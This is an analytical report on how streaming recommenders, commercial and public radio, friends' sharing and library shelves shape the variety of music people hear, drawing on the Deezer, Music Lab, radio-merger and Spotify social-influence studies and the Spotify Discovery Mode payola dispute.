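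RFM repeated songs much more than the subscribers did, yet took 66% of them from outside the top 392 artists, compared with 56% for the algorithmic users. One possible reason is that the ranking reflects what Deezer subscribers play. A station that plays older hits would seem adventurous if subscribers rarely streamed them, even if its own listeners knew them well.

The four kinds of Deezer user were near the middle of the radio stations in the popularity of the music they heard. Koppe, writing for the magazine of the CNRS, the French national research organisation, reports that people who often follow Deezer's algorithm hear less popular music than most FM music stations play. The paper makes a more cautious claim, placing algorithmic and mixed users only slightly on the less popular side of the middle.

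### A station never stops playing

Part of the gap in dispersion comes from the difference in the number of plays. A station that broadcasts about 11 songs an hour, day and night, plays roughly 100,000 a year, while the average subscriber played 5,900. Calculating the figures hour by hour doesn't correct for this, because the station still has about 17 times as many plays in each hour.

No listener hears a station's whole schedule. Suppose a station plays 3,000 different songs in its 100,000 plays, a dispersion of 0.03, like NRJ's. A person who listens to 16 songs a day hears about 5,840 plays in a year. If the station plays all its songs equally often, that person will hear about 2,570 different songs, a dispersion of 0.44, which is higher than that of any group of Deezer users. If 100 hits make up 90% of the schedule, the person will hear only about 630 different songs, a dispersion of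 0.11.

Hit stations are much closer to the second case because they rely on heavy rotation, so the researchers are probably right that their listeners hear more repetition than streaming users. But the size of the difference is uncertain. The researchers could have estimated it better by drawing random samples of 5,900 songs from each station's broadcast logs and scoring those. For FIP, this correction would only strengthen the result. The station had a dispersion of 0.60 despite its long schedule, so a person who listened for an hour a day would seldom hear a song twice.

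### Filter niches

Villermet and colleagues propose the term "filter niches" instead of Pariser's "filter bubble", which suggests that algorithms affect everyone in much the same way. They chose it because the link between recommendations and diversity differed from one kind of user to another. Centre Marc Bloch (2021), the Berlin institute where three of them worked, explains that the influence of recommendation depends on users, their behaviour and probably what they expect from it. Camille Roth, one of the three, told Koppe that the group had studied how users deal with recommendations, rather than the usual question of what recommendations do to users.

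Thomas Louail, another author, went further and said the results rule out both the theory that automated recommendations systematically limit people's choices and the theory that they always lead people to more varied music. The evidence is too weak for that. It shows that groups of users differ, but a recommender could be narrowing every group by a different amount, and one year of listening histories could not reveal this. The randomised experiment on a German news site is better evidence for the idea of niches, because the readers with the narrowest habits narrowed the most.

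Louail also said that the researchers did not yet know what listeners expected or when they used each tool. The only personal details in Deezer's data are the gender and age that people gave when they signed up. Shakespeare and Roth found that self-directed users were more active in the evening, while people who relied on recommendations were more active during the day. Someone may want *Flow* at work and a favourite album at night, so the niches could partly reflect people's daily routines.

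### An earlier French study

Before the Deezer paper, the sociologists Jean-Samuel Beuscart, Samuel Coavoux and Sisley Maillard, who worked for the telecoms company Orange, had linked recommendations to wider listening. Their study, summarised in Orange's *Music recommendation algorithms*, covered 4,000 randomly selected users of a streaming service over five months. Apart from charts, most forms of recommendation led people to less well-known artists than usual. Algorithmic recommendations had the strongest effect, followed by browsing artists' discographies and new releases.

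During the five months, people replayed songs they discovered through algorithms less often than other songs. Higher dispersion could therefore mean that people hear many songs once and forget them. The panel of people who took up Spotify also became slightly less likely to replay new artists, and in both cases the less frequent replaying can be called either sampling or shallowness.

In the Orange study, the people whose listening was most varied were frequent users with more experience of the service, and they were also more inclined to use recommendations. As with Deezer, keen listeners might both explore more and use more of the app's features, so it is hard to attribute the variety to the recommender.

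Orange also reports that these 4,000 people played about nine times as many different songs in five months as all French radio stations broadcast in a year. They played nearly a million different songs, which implies a little over 100,000 for radio. This measures the panel's collective diversity rather than any one person's range. The average user played 1,149 different songs, about 1% of the radio total, and a quarter of users played 359 or fewer. Of the songs the panel played, 39% were played only once in total.

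### What French stations can show about radio

Neither study observed radio listeners. Villermet and colleagues knew what the stations broadcast but not how many people heard it, and they counted FIP and NRJ as one station each. If 90% of listeners chose NRJ and 10% chose FIP, 37% of the songs they heard would be by the top 73 artists, compared with 25% on Deezer. If the two audiences were equal, the share would be about 21%. Whether radio concentrates listening on fewer artists than streaming therefore depends on the stations' audience sizes, which the paper doesn't include.

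Radio listeners also switch stations, and many play records or stream music. Someone who listens to RFM in the car and FIP in the kitchen hears a wider range of music than either station plays alone.

The study also did not measure how much listeners differ from one another, but radio should make the listeners of one station more alike than streaming would. Two people who listen to NRJ at the same time hear the same songs, while two Deezer subscribers rarely do. A country with many stations could still have listeners who differ widely.

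Publicly funded music stations and quotas for French-language songs affect what French radio plays. The comparison would probably favour streaming more in a country where commercial hit stations have most of the market. All the Deezer users paid for the service. In Spotify's data, free users chose a much narrower range of music than subscribers did, so a comparison that included free users might favour streaming less.

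## American commercial radio after 1996

Commercial stations dominate American radio. In the 1990s, non-commercial stations had a very small fraction of the audience, according to Berry and Waldfogel's *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?* (2001). A 1996 law let companies buy many more stations, and critics blame the resulting chains for short, interchangeable playlists. Playlists were short and often overlapped, but there is little evidence that the mergers reduced the range of music within each city.

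### How a station picks its songs

A commercial music station sells advertising at prices that depend on how many people are listening. The station picks a format, such as country or Top 40, that suits the audience its advertisers want. A programme director then chooses the songs, usually with audience research. In call-out research, interviewers phone listeners, play them a few seconds of each song and ask whether they know it, like it or are tired of it. To test older songs, a station may play hundreds of such clips to a roomful of people.

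Tests that play listeners a few seconds of each song favour music they already know, because a short clip of an unfamiliar song gives them little to judge. Airplay makes a song familiar, which helps it in the next test, so radio had a feedback loop long before recommender systems.

A badly chosen song also hurts a radio station more than a streaming service. A Spotify user who dislikes a song can skip it and stay in the app, while a radio listener has to put up with it or change station. If 10,000 people are listening, and a familiar song drives away 2% of them and an unfamiliar one 6%, the unfamiliar song loses the station 400 more people, some of whom won't come back that day. It is a bad choice even though 94% of the audience stayed. People in the industry told the economist Andrew Sweeting that many stations also want to be predictable, to attract casual listeners who have the radio on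 in the background.

The safest policy is therefore a short list of proven songs in heavy rotation. The average station in Sweeting's *The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning* (2010) played 1,367 songs, counting repeats, by 177 artists from Monday to Friday. Berry and Waldfogel report that in one week of 1998 the top 30 songs on alternative rock stations made up 60% of all plays. If the same share held at Sweeting's average station, each of the top 30 songs would play about 27 times in five days, or once every four and a half hours. A person who listened for an hour on each of those days would hear about 57 songs, 34 of them from the top 30, and would have about a two in three chance of hearing any particular top 30 song.

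This estimate combines a figure for one format with an average over seven, and the number one song would get many more plays than number 30. It still helps explain why the French hit stations in the Deezer study scored so low for variety.

### What the 1996 Act changed

Until 1996, a company could own at most 20 AM and 20 FM stations nationwide, and at most three or four in one local market, depending on the market's size. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 abolished the national limit and raised the local ones.

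| Commercial stations in the market | Most that one company may own | Most it may own on AM or on FM |
|---|---|---|
| 45 or more | 8 | 5 |
| 30 to 44 | 7 | 4 |
| 15 to 29 | 6 | 4 |
| 14 or fewer | 5, and no more than half the stations | 3 |

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, approved transfers of almost 4,000 stations in 1996. DiCola (2006) wrote *False Premises, False Promises* for the Future of Music Coalition, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for musicians. He reports that the four largest companies raised their share of radio advertising revenue from 12% in 1993 to 50% in 2004, and had 48% of listeners by 2005. He also reports that radio listening had fallen 22% since 1989, seven years before the 1996 Act, so the mergers can't be the whole explanation.

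Economic theory doesn't predict whether mergers make programming more or less varied. Berry and Waldfogel give an example in which a merger makes it more varied. They place listeners evenly along a line from 0 to 1, according to the kind of programme they like. Each person listens to the nearest station, and listens less the further away it is. Two rival stations both settle in the middle, at ½, and each gets 0.375 of the possible listening time. A company that buys both gains nothing when one station takes listeners from the other, so it moves them to ¼ and ¾. Each then gets 0.4375, and listeners have two kinds of programme instead of one.

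With other costs, the same model gives the opposite result. Three independent stations might sit at ⅕, ½ and ⅘, and a company that bought all three would close one and place the others at ¼ and ¾. An owner might also keep its stations closer together than listeners would like, to leave no gap wide enough for a newcomer.

### Mergers and the number of formats

Berry and Waldfogel used the new local ownership limits as a natural experiment. The Act let one company own more stations in larger markets, so if mergers affect variety, the number of formats should have changed most in those markets. They compared 243 markets in 1993 and 1997.

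| Stations received in 1993 | Markets | Change in owners | Change in stations | Change in formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 55 | −0.3 | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| 15 to 29 | 149 | −3.6 | +3.4 | +3.4 |
| 30 or more | 39 | −9.0 | +1.2 | +4.2 |
| All markets | 243 | −3.7 | +3.2 | +3.4 |

Big cities lost the most owners and gained the fewest stations, yet they gained the most formats. In the researchers' main estimate, each owner a market lost added about 0.15 formats. The average market lost 3.7 owners, so mergers would explain about 0.6 formats out of the 3.4 it gained.

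Even this small effect is uncertain. It vanished when Berry and Waldfogel allowed for trends that began before 1993, in the 158 markets where they could do so. Sweeting notes that the FCC, using a different list, found that the number of formats grew more slowly in large markets after the Act. Berry and Waldfogel found firmer evidence that mergers held back the launch of new stations without reducing the number of formats.

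### More formats, many of the same songs

The number of radio formats depends on who names them. The directory Berry and Waldfogel used listed 46 formats in 1997, including hybrids such as "adult contemporary/contemporary hit radio". That hybrid grew from 0.18% of stations to 2.01% in four years, while plain adult contemporary shrank. Berry and Waldfogel treat such hybrids as added variety.

The Future of Music Coalition called this kind of variety misleading. According to Next TV's *FMC: Radio diversity is propaganda*, the coalition told the FCC that the Urban and rhythmic Top 40 formats shared 38 songs on their 50-song playlists, an overlap of 76%. In 18 other pairs of formats, the overlap was 18% to 58%. In DiCola's 2006 report, the highest overlap between differently named formats is 80%.

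The number of formats can therefore rise while the number of different songs on the air falls. Suppose a city has three formats that each play 50 songs, with none in common, for a total of 150. A few years later it has four 50-song formats in two pairs. The formats in each pair share 38 songs, with no overlap between the pairs. Each pair plays 50 + 50 − 38 = 62 different songs, so the city now hears 124.

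Most formats overlap less than that. Berry and Waldfogel compared the top 30 songs of each format in a week of 1998 and found that no two formats shared more than 20. Rock and alternative had 14 in common, and none of the country or jazz songs appeared in any other format's top 30. Adding a jazz station to a city that has none brings in much more new music than adding another kind of rock station. DiCola found that smaller companies owned almost all the stations in niche formats such as jazz, bluegrass and folk, while owners at or above the local ownership limit concentrated on eight formats.

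The National Association of Broadcasters, the industry's lobby, replied to DiCola that the number of general formats on local radio had risen by 7.5% since 2001, and that the average market had gained 22.2% more specific formats (NAB, 2006). If both figures are right, the number of specific formats grew about three times as fast as the number of general ones, as one would expect if many of the new formats were variations on existing ones. Both sides could be correct, because the broadcasters counted format names and the coalition compared songs. But a high overlap in songs in one year doesn't show that mergers caused it, since similar formats may have shared as many songs before 1996.

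### What merged stations played

Sweeting avoided the problem of labels by using logs of the songs stations played. The logs covered 1,094 stations during the first working week of each month from April 1998 to December 2001. He looked at pairs of stations with the same format in the same city, such as two rock stations in Denver, and compared their playlists before and after they came under one owner. The data included 688 pairs and 46 changes between separate and common ownership.

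One of Sweeting's measures is the share of a station's plays that goes to artists the other station never plays. It averaged 55% for pairs with separate owners, and common ownership raised it by about 7 percentage points, so sister stations became less alike. His other measure, the angle between two lists of artists weighted by plays, is much like the cosine similarity that recommender systems use, and it gave the same result. The playlists moved apart during the six months after a merger and had not been doing so beforehand. This makes it less likely that something else caused both the merger and the change, although he had no natural experiment like Berry and Waldfogel's.

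The merged stations' playlists also became more like those of their remaining rivals. Suppose three rock stations, A, B and C, play 100 artists each. A and B have 40 artists in common, A and C have 20, and B and C have none, so the three together play 240 artists. A and B merge, and A replaces ten artists that B also plays with ten from C's list. A now has 30 artists in common with each of the others, and the three stations still play 240 in total. Sweeting likewise found that mergers had no significant effect on the total number of artists in a format, except that the number rose by 7% when one company came to own all the stations he observed in the format.

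Merged pairs of stations gained almost 10% in audience within a year, while their rivals lost about as much, so the mergers didn't attract new listeners to the format. The mergers also left the amount of advertising nearly unchanged, at around 12 minutes an hour.

These results concern one city at a time, and listeners in different cities could still have grown more alike. In an FCC staff paper, *Radio Market Structure and Music Diversity*, Williams, Brown and Alexander (2002) found that songs within the same format became slightly less diverse across local markets. DiCola reports that the playlists of sister stations with the same format can overlap by up to 97%, and that the average overlap in large companies usually exceeds 50%. His figures would be more informative alongside the overlap between stations with different owners, because any two country stations share many hits. In earlier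 work, Sweeting found that national ownership made playlists only slightly more alike.

None of these researchers followed individual listeners. Someone who switches between two rock stations probably hears a few more artists if the same company owns both, while someone who stays with one station may notice no difference.

### Payola and Discovery Mode

Airplay sells records, which gives record companies a reason to pay for it. Dertouzos (2008), in a study commissioned by the National Association of Broadcasters, estimated that radio airplay raised sales in every genre. Undisclosed payment for airplay is called payola. Congress changed the law in 1960 after a scandal over bribes to disc jockeys. A station may take money to play a song if it tells its listeners. Hiding the payment is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

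Record companies continued to give stations gifts and payments for airplay. In 2005 Sony BMG paid $10 million to settle an investigation into the practice by New York's attorney general. In 2007 Clear Channel, CBS Radio, Citadel and Entercom paid the FCC a combined $12.5 million. The four groups also signed a voluntary agreement in response to the evidence, according to Tape Op's *Radio Ownership and Independent Music* (2009).

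The settlements barely changed the playlists. The Future of Music Coalition compared national airplay from 2005 to 2008, and the major labels' share stayed between 78% and 82%, according to the Benton Institute's *Radio Stations Playing Same Old Songs*. Payola may have continued in other forms, or it may never have been the main reason for the majors' share, since a programme director who fears losing listeners would choose well-promoted hits without a bribe.

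Spotify's Discovery Mode, which Liz Pelly criticised in *Mood Machine*, lets labels and artists mark songs they want its recommender system to favour. They pay nothing in advance but accept a lower royalty when the song is played through the feature. If a label gives up 30% of its royalty, it needs about 1,430 plays to earn what 1,000 would have earned before, so the offer is worthwhile only if the extra exposure adds at least 43% more plays. If every label marked its songs, no song would gain an advantage and all would earn less.

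Discovery Mode resembles payola because a financial concession can influence what people hear. But a station that takes a bribe plays the song to everyone tuned in, while most Spotify plays start from people's own choices. The two also differ in disclosure, because Spotify tells users about the feature in general terms. Genevieve Capolongo, a subscriber who sued the company, wants it to disclose when commercial deals have influenced recommendations. The federal payola rules don't settle this dispute, because they apply to broadcasters.

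Capolongo sued in New York in November 2025 under the state's consumer protection laws. She says she has long preferred music outside the mainstream and subscribed for personalised playlists, but that Spotify kept recommending artists such as Drake and Justin Bieber. Spotify called the allegations "nonsense". In a statement printed by Legal Newsline, the company said the feature works only in Radio, Autoplay and certain Mixes, and that it "doesn't buy plays, it doesn't affect editorial playlists".

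In April 2026 Koeltl (2026), the judge in *Capolongo v Spotify*, ruled that the plaintiff had accepted Spotify's terms of use and must take her claims to individual arbitration. She had argued that filing there would cost her $215, while her damages would be $5 to $21. Koeltl replied that the court's filing fee was $405. He dismissed the claims she had brought on behalf of other users and, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in ‘payola’ lawsuit* (2026), put the case on hold until the arbitration ends. He did not decide who was right, and The IP Press' *Capolongo v. Spotify and Platform-Controlled Dispute Design* (2026) stresses that he did not find Discovery Mode lawful.

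By June 2026 the law firm Labaton Keller Sucharow was also signing up Spotify users with similar complaints, though it has since stopped taking new clients (*Did Spotify Mislead You About Personalized Music Recommendations?*, 2026). On 22 April 2026 the attorney general of Texas, Ken Paxton, demanded information from Spotify, Apple Music, Pandora, Amazon Music and YouTube Music as part of an investigation into whether they took undisclosed payments to promote music (Benesch, 2026). The investigation still appears to be open. A federal judge in California permanently dismissed a different class action against Spotify, over bots that inflate play counts (Law360, *Spotify Beats Rapper's Bot-Streaming Royalty Suit For Good*).

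Even if Capolongo's account of her recommendations is accurate, it doesn't show that Discovery Mode caused them. A recommender with ordinary popularity bias would also offer her Drake. Discovery Mode could make recommendations narrower if labels mostly marked songs by established stars, or broader if little-known artists used it more. To find out, researchers would need to know which songs labels mark and how often Spotify would have recommended them anyway.

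### Public, college and community stations

American non-commercial stations rely on donations, grants and university support, and may not sell advertising. The FCC reserves the bottom of the FM band for them. Many public stations broadcast mainly news, classical music or jazz. At many college and community stations, volunteers choose their own records, and the station loses no advertising revenue if listeners tune out during an unfamiliar song. These stations have good reason to play music that commercial radio leaves out.

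There is little measured evidence of how much of the music on non-commercial stations is new or rarely heard. The Benton Institute mentions modest gains for independent labels between 2005 and 2008 on non-commercial stations with the adult album alternative format, which mixes rock, folk and singer-songwriters. But a record's label is only a rough guide, because independent labels can have hits and major labels can release records that few people ever hear. The best figures come from France, where the publicly funded station FIP repeated songs far less often than any hit station did.

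Non-commercial stations increase the variety of music on the air in a city more than the variety most people there hear. Suppose a hit station plays 300 different songs a week and a college station plays 1,200 others, bringing the total to 1,500. If the college station has 2% of the audience, 98% of listening still goes to the same 300 songs.

### How old the songs are

There are few recent public figures on the age of the songs American stations play. Firms such as Mediabase, which supplied Sweeting's logs, sell airplay data to the radio and music industries. Hellman and Vilkko (2019), in *Is There Diversity on Popular Music Radio?*, propose a way for researchers to analyse playlists themselves. They measure repetition, the period and origin of the music, and who owns the recordings as separate parts of diversity.

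The age of a station's songs and how often it repeats them need separate measures, because a station can play only new releases and still have a very narrow playlist. Top 40 stations play current hits and oldies stations play songs from decades ago, but either can repeat the same few dozen all day. A station that plays 30 songs from this year offers newer music than one that plays 600 songs from 1965 to 1985, but far less variety.

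## Friends and other listeners: the Music Lab experiment and studies of social networks

People learn what others are playing from charts, which are the same for everyone, and from friends, whose tips are usually meant for one person. In the Music Lab experiment, which had 14,341 participants, those who could see how often strangers had downloaded each song concentrated their downloads on fewer songs, and it became harder to predict which songs would be most popular. Friends, one of the main sources of new music in surveys of American listeners, seem to work differently. They mostly introduce listeners to new artists in styles they already like.

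### Eight worlds and a group choosing alone

Nobody can rerun a year of pop music to check whether the same songs would become hits again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, addressed this problem with a website called Music Lab, where separate groups of people chose from the same 48 songs by little-known bands. The researchers showed the list to a student radio DJ and a music editor, and neither recognised a single band or song. They recruited participants between October 2004 and March 2005, mostly through a website popular with American teenagers and young adults.

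Participants clicked on a song to hear it, rated it from one to five stars and could then download it for free. A fifth of them saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero.

The researchers ran the Music Lab experiment twice, with about 7,000 different people each time. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each person. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top.

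### Bigger hits that were harder to predict

The researchers used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally downloads were spread across the songs. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that chose alone, so the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular ones less so. Inequality was greater in the second experiment than in the first.

To measure unpredictability, Salganik and colleagues compared each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds. If a song gets 10% of downloads in one world, 4% in another and 1% in a third, the differences are 6, 9 and 3 percentage points, which average 6. Chance produces some difference, so they also split the people who chose alone into random halves and compared those. The worlds differed more than the halves did, and the gap was again largest in the second experiment. Since the worlds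 had the same songs and similar people, the differences presumably grew out of a few early downloads that later participants followed.

A song's quality still affected its success. Salganik and colleagues defined quality as a song's share of downloads among the people who chose alone, which measures what this audience liked, not artistic merit. They found that the best songs rarely did badly in any world and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

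Differences between the two experiments are harder to interpret than differences within each one. The participants were 36% female in the first experiment and 74% in the second. Sorting the list also made the counts more prominent and put the popular songs at the top, and people who always start at the top of a page will play those songs more even if they ignore the counts.

The experiment also can't show whether visible popularity narrows what an individual hears, because the typical participant played one song and downloaded none. People who saw the sorted list played an average of 3.5 songs each, compared with 3.9 for those who chose alone at the same time. The corresponding averages in the first experiment were 3.8 and 3.7, so there is no consistent pattern.

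### Charts and personal advice

The download counts worked like a chart, and they resemble a recommender with strong popularity bias, since both show the next listener what earlier listeners played. Downloads in each world concentrated on fewer songs, but the favourites were not the same in every world. If two songs split the downloads 80/20 in one world and 20/80 in another with the same number of downloads, their combined totals are equal. Separate national charts or local scenes could therefore preserve variety that a single worldwide chart would lose.

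Salganik and colleagues did not test advice from friends. Participants couldn't share opinions, and the download counts didn't show who liked a song or why. The researchers expected social influence to be far stronger in real life, where marketing, critics and the media add to it. But even strong influence from friends need not push everyone towards the same song, as a shared download count does, because different friends may recommend different songs.

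Dewan and colleagues (2017), in *Popularity or Proximity*, studied an online music community where users could see a song's total likes and their friends' likes. According to Loh (2022), in *Selection, Consumption, and New Music Exploration in an Online Social Network*, they found that friends' likes had the stronger influence and that the two signals could substitute for each other. Loh also cites a study of an anime-watching community in which information from the whole network had more effect than information from direct contacts, so which source has more influence may depend on the site.

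### Choosing similar friends or copying them

Friends can widen a person's taste only if they listen to different music. People tend to befriend others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily, and this makes the influence of friends hard to measure. If two friends both love jazz, they may have met because of it, one may have introduced the other to it, or both may have started listening to the same radio station.

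To tell whether friends chose each other for their shared tastes or acquired those tastes from each other, researchers need to know who liked what before the friendship began. For a 2012 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Kevin Lewis, Marco Gonzalez and Jason Kaufman followed a cohort of college students on Facebook for four years, tracking their friendships and the music, films and books they listed as favourites. Their statistical model treated changes in friendships and tastes as a series of small steps, in which a student gains or drops a friend or a favourite. They used it to estimate how much shared tastes affected new friendships and how much friends' tastes affected new favourites.

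Students who shared certain tastes in music or films were more likely to become friends, but shared taste in books made no difference. Tastes hardly spread between friends. According to the Harvard Gazette's *taste test* (2012), the only exception was an interest in classical music or jazz. Lewis said that people easily think of times when a friend's taste influenced theirs, but "don't remember the myriad instances that it doesn't happen".

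The study is better evidence about the tastes people claim than about what they listen to, because its finding concerns the favourites students listed on a public profile. Someone can play a friend's favourite album for a month without adding the band to their page, and people may choose their listed favourites partly to make an impression.

Researchers who used listening records got a different answer. *Temporal influence over the Last.fm social network* (2013) compares when friends played the same music with when random pairs did, to remove the effect of album releases, concerts and news that reach everybody. The researchers concluded that friends influence one another and that homophily does not fully explain their shared listening. Both results could be right if friends affect what a person plays this week but seldom change what the person would call a favourite.

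### How much taste connected listeners share

In *Networked Tastes* (2026), Moscati, Xu and Schedl measured how similar connected listeners' tastes are among 17,680 Last.fm users. They listed each person's 50 most-played artists and grouped artists into clusters of related styles, because genre labels such as "garage rock" and "punk rock" overlap.

| Measure | Directly connected users | Random pairs of users |
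|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index of their top 50 artists | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Artists in common, worked out from the index | about 6.5 | about 2 |
| Cosine similarity of their mix of styles | 0.45 | 0.21 |

Two lists of 50 artists with 6.5 in common contain 93.5 different artists, which gives a Jaccard index of 6.5 / 93.5, or 0.07. The paper gives 3.5 shared artists, but that is 7% of 50 and doesn't fit the paper's own formula.

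Connected users share far more top artists than strangers do, but still not many. More than 40 of a typical contact's 50 top artists are missing from the user's own list, so the contact has plenty to recommend, though many of those artists will be in styles the user already listens to.

Moscati and colleagues also tested whether a recommender based on what people played became more accurate when it was given data on whom they followed. The added data did not improve its accuracy, which was 0.1326 with the data and 0.1329 without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

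People with the least mainstream taste resembled their contacts more than they resembled the average user, while the most mainstream users were closer to the average. Contacts may therefore be a better guide than charts for fans of obscure music.

*My friends also prefer diverse music* (Duricic, Kowald and colleagues, 2021) reports that friends also resemble each other in how widely they listen. It cites research on two Chinese platforms, NetEase Music and Weibo, in which people with narrow taste had more similar music taste to one another, and people with wide taste struggled to find friends who shared it. If that is typical, friends widen taste least for people whose taste is narrowest. Moscati and colleagues found that connected users differed only slightly less in how widely they listened than random pairs did.

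Last.fm connections are an imperfect stand-in for friendship. The average user in *Networked Tastes* had fewer than two, and only 55% of the connections were mutual. Moscati and colleagues also had no record of how tastes changed, so they couldn't tell whether users chose contacts with similar tastes or copied their contacts' tastes.

### Do acquaintances bring newer music?

In *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that acquaintances are better sources of new information than close friends. A person's close friends tend to know one another and so hear the same things. A link between two separate circles is therefore usually a weak one, such as one with a former colleague or a cousin's flatmate. Among the job changers Granovetter studied, most of those who had heard about their new job through a contact saw that contact only occasionally or rarely.

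For music, the argument implies that a workmate from a different crowd will know bands that a best friend doesn't. Weak ties could therefore be better than close friends at introducing people to new bands, but worse at suggesting ones they like enough to return to.

Babul, Hristova and colleagues (2024), in *Link Me Baby One More Time*, studied whether people keep listening to a new artist after another user sends them a song. They analysed 2.72 million song links that Spotify users sent each other between April and June 2023. They included only links to artists the receiver had never played, and only when the receiver opened the link and listened for at least 30 seconds. For 47% of these links, the receiver played two or more of the artist's tracks in the following week.

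Shared links were more likely to gain a new listener when the sender and receiver had a stronger tie. The success rate was 44% for pairs who had never interacted on Spotify before, 48% for pairs who had interacted once and 50% for pairs who had interacted five times, after which it stopped rising. Links in private messages also did better than links in public posts. Weaker ties connected people with less similar taste, as Granovetter's argument implies. The average cosine similarity between the pair's tastes was 0.50 when the receiver had never sent the sender a link, and 0.58 when they had. But both figures are far above the 0.11 for random pairs, so even weak ties mostly connected people with related taste.

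Tie strength mattered little compared with the sender's enthusiasm. Given one link that succeeded and one that failed, a model using only tie strength would identify the successful one 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A model using only how much the sender had played the artist in the previous week would do so 70% of the time.

Babul and colleagues could not test whether acquaintances send more unfamiliar artists than close friends do, because every link in their sample led to an unfamiliar artist. Suppose a close friend sends ten links, three of them to artists the receiver has never played, and an acquaintance sends ten links, six of them to such artists. If the friend's links succeed 50% of the time and the acquaintance's 44%, the friend adds an average of 1.5 new artists and the acquaintance about 2.6. The acquaintance would widen the receiver's listening more, despite being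 less persuasive. It is unknown whether real acquaintances send that many more unfamiliar artists.

### Similar contacts persuade, different ones surprise

In *Wide Social Influence and the Emergence of the Unexpected*, the Sweden-based sociologists Arvidsson, Hedström and Keuschnigg (2025) used public playlists from 2016 to separate social influence from shared taste. When someone a user followed adopted an artist, the researchers checked whether the user adopted the same artist within a week. They compared these users with others of similar taste whose contacts had not adopted the artist. A contact's choice made adoption 3.6 times as likely. With randomly chosen comparison users, the figure was 9.6, which means that much of the apparent influence was homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves.

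The table splits the results by how well the artist fitted the user's taste and by how similar the user's taste was to that of the people they followed. The cut-off for each is the midpoint of the data.

| Artist's fit with the user's taste | Taste shared with contacts | Adoptions per 10,000 exposures | Effect of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Little | 2.5 | 3.6 times as likely |
| Poor | Much | 3.3 | 4.8 times |
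| Good | Little | 10.6 | 2.8 times |
| Good | Much | 24.8 | 3.9 times |

Exposure through contacts raised the odds of adoption most for artists outside a user's usual taste, but those odds started so low that few people took these artists up. About 44% of exposures were to artists who fitted the user's taste poorly, yet 89% of adoptions were of artists who fitted it well. Contacts therefore mostly added more of what people already liked. Contacts with similar taste were more persuasive for both kinds of artist.

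The researchers couldn't be sure that users noticed what their contacts had added, so recommendations that people do see may have more influence than the study found. The data also cover only people who follow others on Spotify, and following someone can be a weaker tie than knowing them.

Less similar contacts tended to expose users to more novel artists, according to Linköping University (2025), where the researchers work. People ignore suggestions from someone whose taste is too different from theirs, and someone whose taste is too similar has nothing new to suggest, so partial overlap works best. This is close to Granovetter's idea, but it concerns how similar two people's tastes are, not how well they know each other. Even best friends can have very different tastes.

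Arvidsson and colleagues also simulated a population of listeners who chose partly by their own taste and partly by copying the people they followed. The most popular artists differed from those that people's original tastes would have predicted, but only when copying was strong and connected people with partly different tastes. Music Lab had produced surprise hits with only download counts. The researchers checked their simulation result with further simulations in which copying had a weight of 75% to 99% in each choice. That is hard to reconcile with the behavior of real users, who took up about 12 in 10,000 of the artists their contacts added.

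Loh found a similar split among people who buy music on Bandcamp, a site where independent musicians sell albums and buyers can follow one another. He compared what each followed person bought in the three months before and after the follow began, because the follower could see only the later purchases. Followers were 2.61 times as likely to buy the same album when they could see the purchase. The effect was stronger for artists new to the follower and weaker for unfamiliar styles.

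Shared taste was also the best predictor of whom people followed on Bandcamp, partly because the site suggests people to follow based on shared albums, artists and contacts. But users favoured people with more varied collections, which suggests that they wanted some variety from those they followed.

### Range, crowding and likeness among friends

None of these researchers measured the range of music people heard before and after they gained a friend. The evidence from Spotify and Bandcamp suggests that friends introduce people to new artists more than to new styles. How much a person gains also depends on whether their friends share music. *Social Streaming*, which draws on focus groups with 124 users of Spotify or Tidal, describes people who share nothing, people who choose carefully what to share and with whom, and people who share everything.

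Friends probably concentrate listening on the most popular artists less than charts do. Arvidsson and colleagues found that a contact's influence was stronger for less popular artists, and Babul and colleagues found that having friends who already played an artist made more difference when the artist was little known. Both effects would move plays away from the biggest stars. However, Arvidsson and colleagues left the 250 most popular artists out of their main analysis, and neither team added up plays across the whole audience. Friends also pass on hits, and a person whose friends all play the same star has one more reason to play that star too.

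Influence between friends should make their tastes more alike, but it would barely change the average similarity between all listeners. Suppose 1,000 people form 100 circles of ten friends, and everyone in a circle plays identical music while the circles have nothing in common. Each person then matches only nine of the other 999, so fewer than 1% of pairs are alike. A researcher who compared random pairs would conclude that listeners differ enormously, although all friends have the same taste.

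## Library shelves and liner notes

Friends mostly suggest music close to what a person already likes. Library shelves and liner notes don't depend on anyone's listening history, since every visitor sees the same shelf and every buyer gets the same notes. Researchers have studied both far less than streaming. Most of the useful figures on libraries concern books, and the case for liner notes rests mainly on examples and musicians' recollections.

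### How a shelf widens the choice

A public librarian buys for a whole town on a fixed budget. Some people want opera and others want reggae, so the library stocks both, and a borrower who came for one walks past the other. A streaming service holds far more music than any library, but its home screen recommends what each subscriber seems likely to play.

Libraries usually shelve books by subject, and CDs by genre and then by artist. In the jazz section, Miles Davis's CDs may be near those of the singer Blossom Dearie and the saxophonist Paul Desmond because all three surnames begin with D. Shelf position affects what people take home. Loan records show a strong "neighbour effect", in which people are more likely to borrow a book near another borrowed book. Browsing could explain this, as could the fact that neighbours on a subject shelf cover the same topic, since a student writing an essay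 might have found both books in the catalogue.

Staff can also ask why someone liked an album. If two people have just returned *Kind of Blue*, a librarian might offer Erik Satie's piano music to the one who liked its calm and Chet Baker to the one who liked the trumpet. A recommender that uses only play history would treat the two alike.

Unlike a streaming service, a library can also run out of a popular album. If it owns four copies and lends each for three weeks, it can lend the album at most 69 times a year, and anyone who finds every copy checked out has to wait or take something else.

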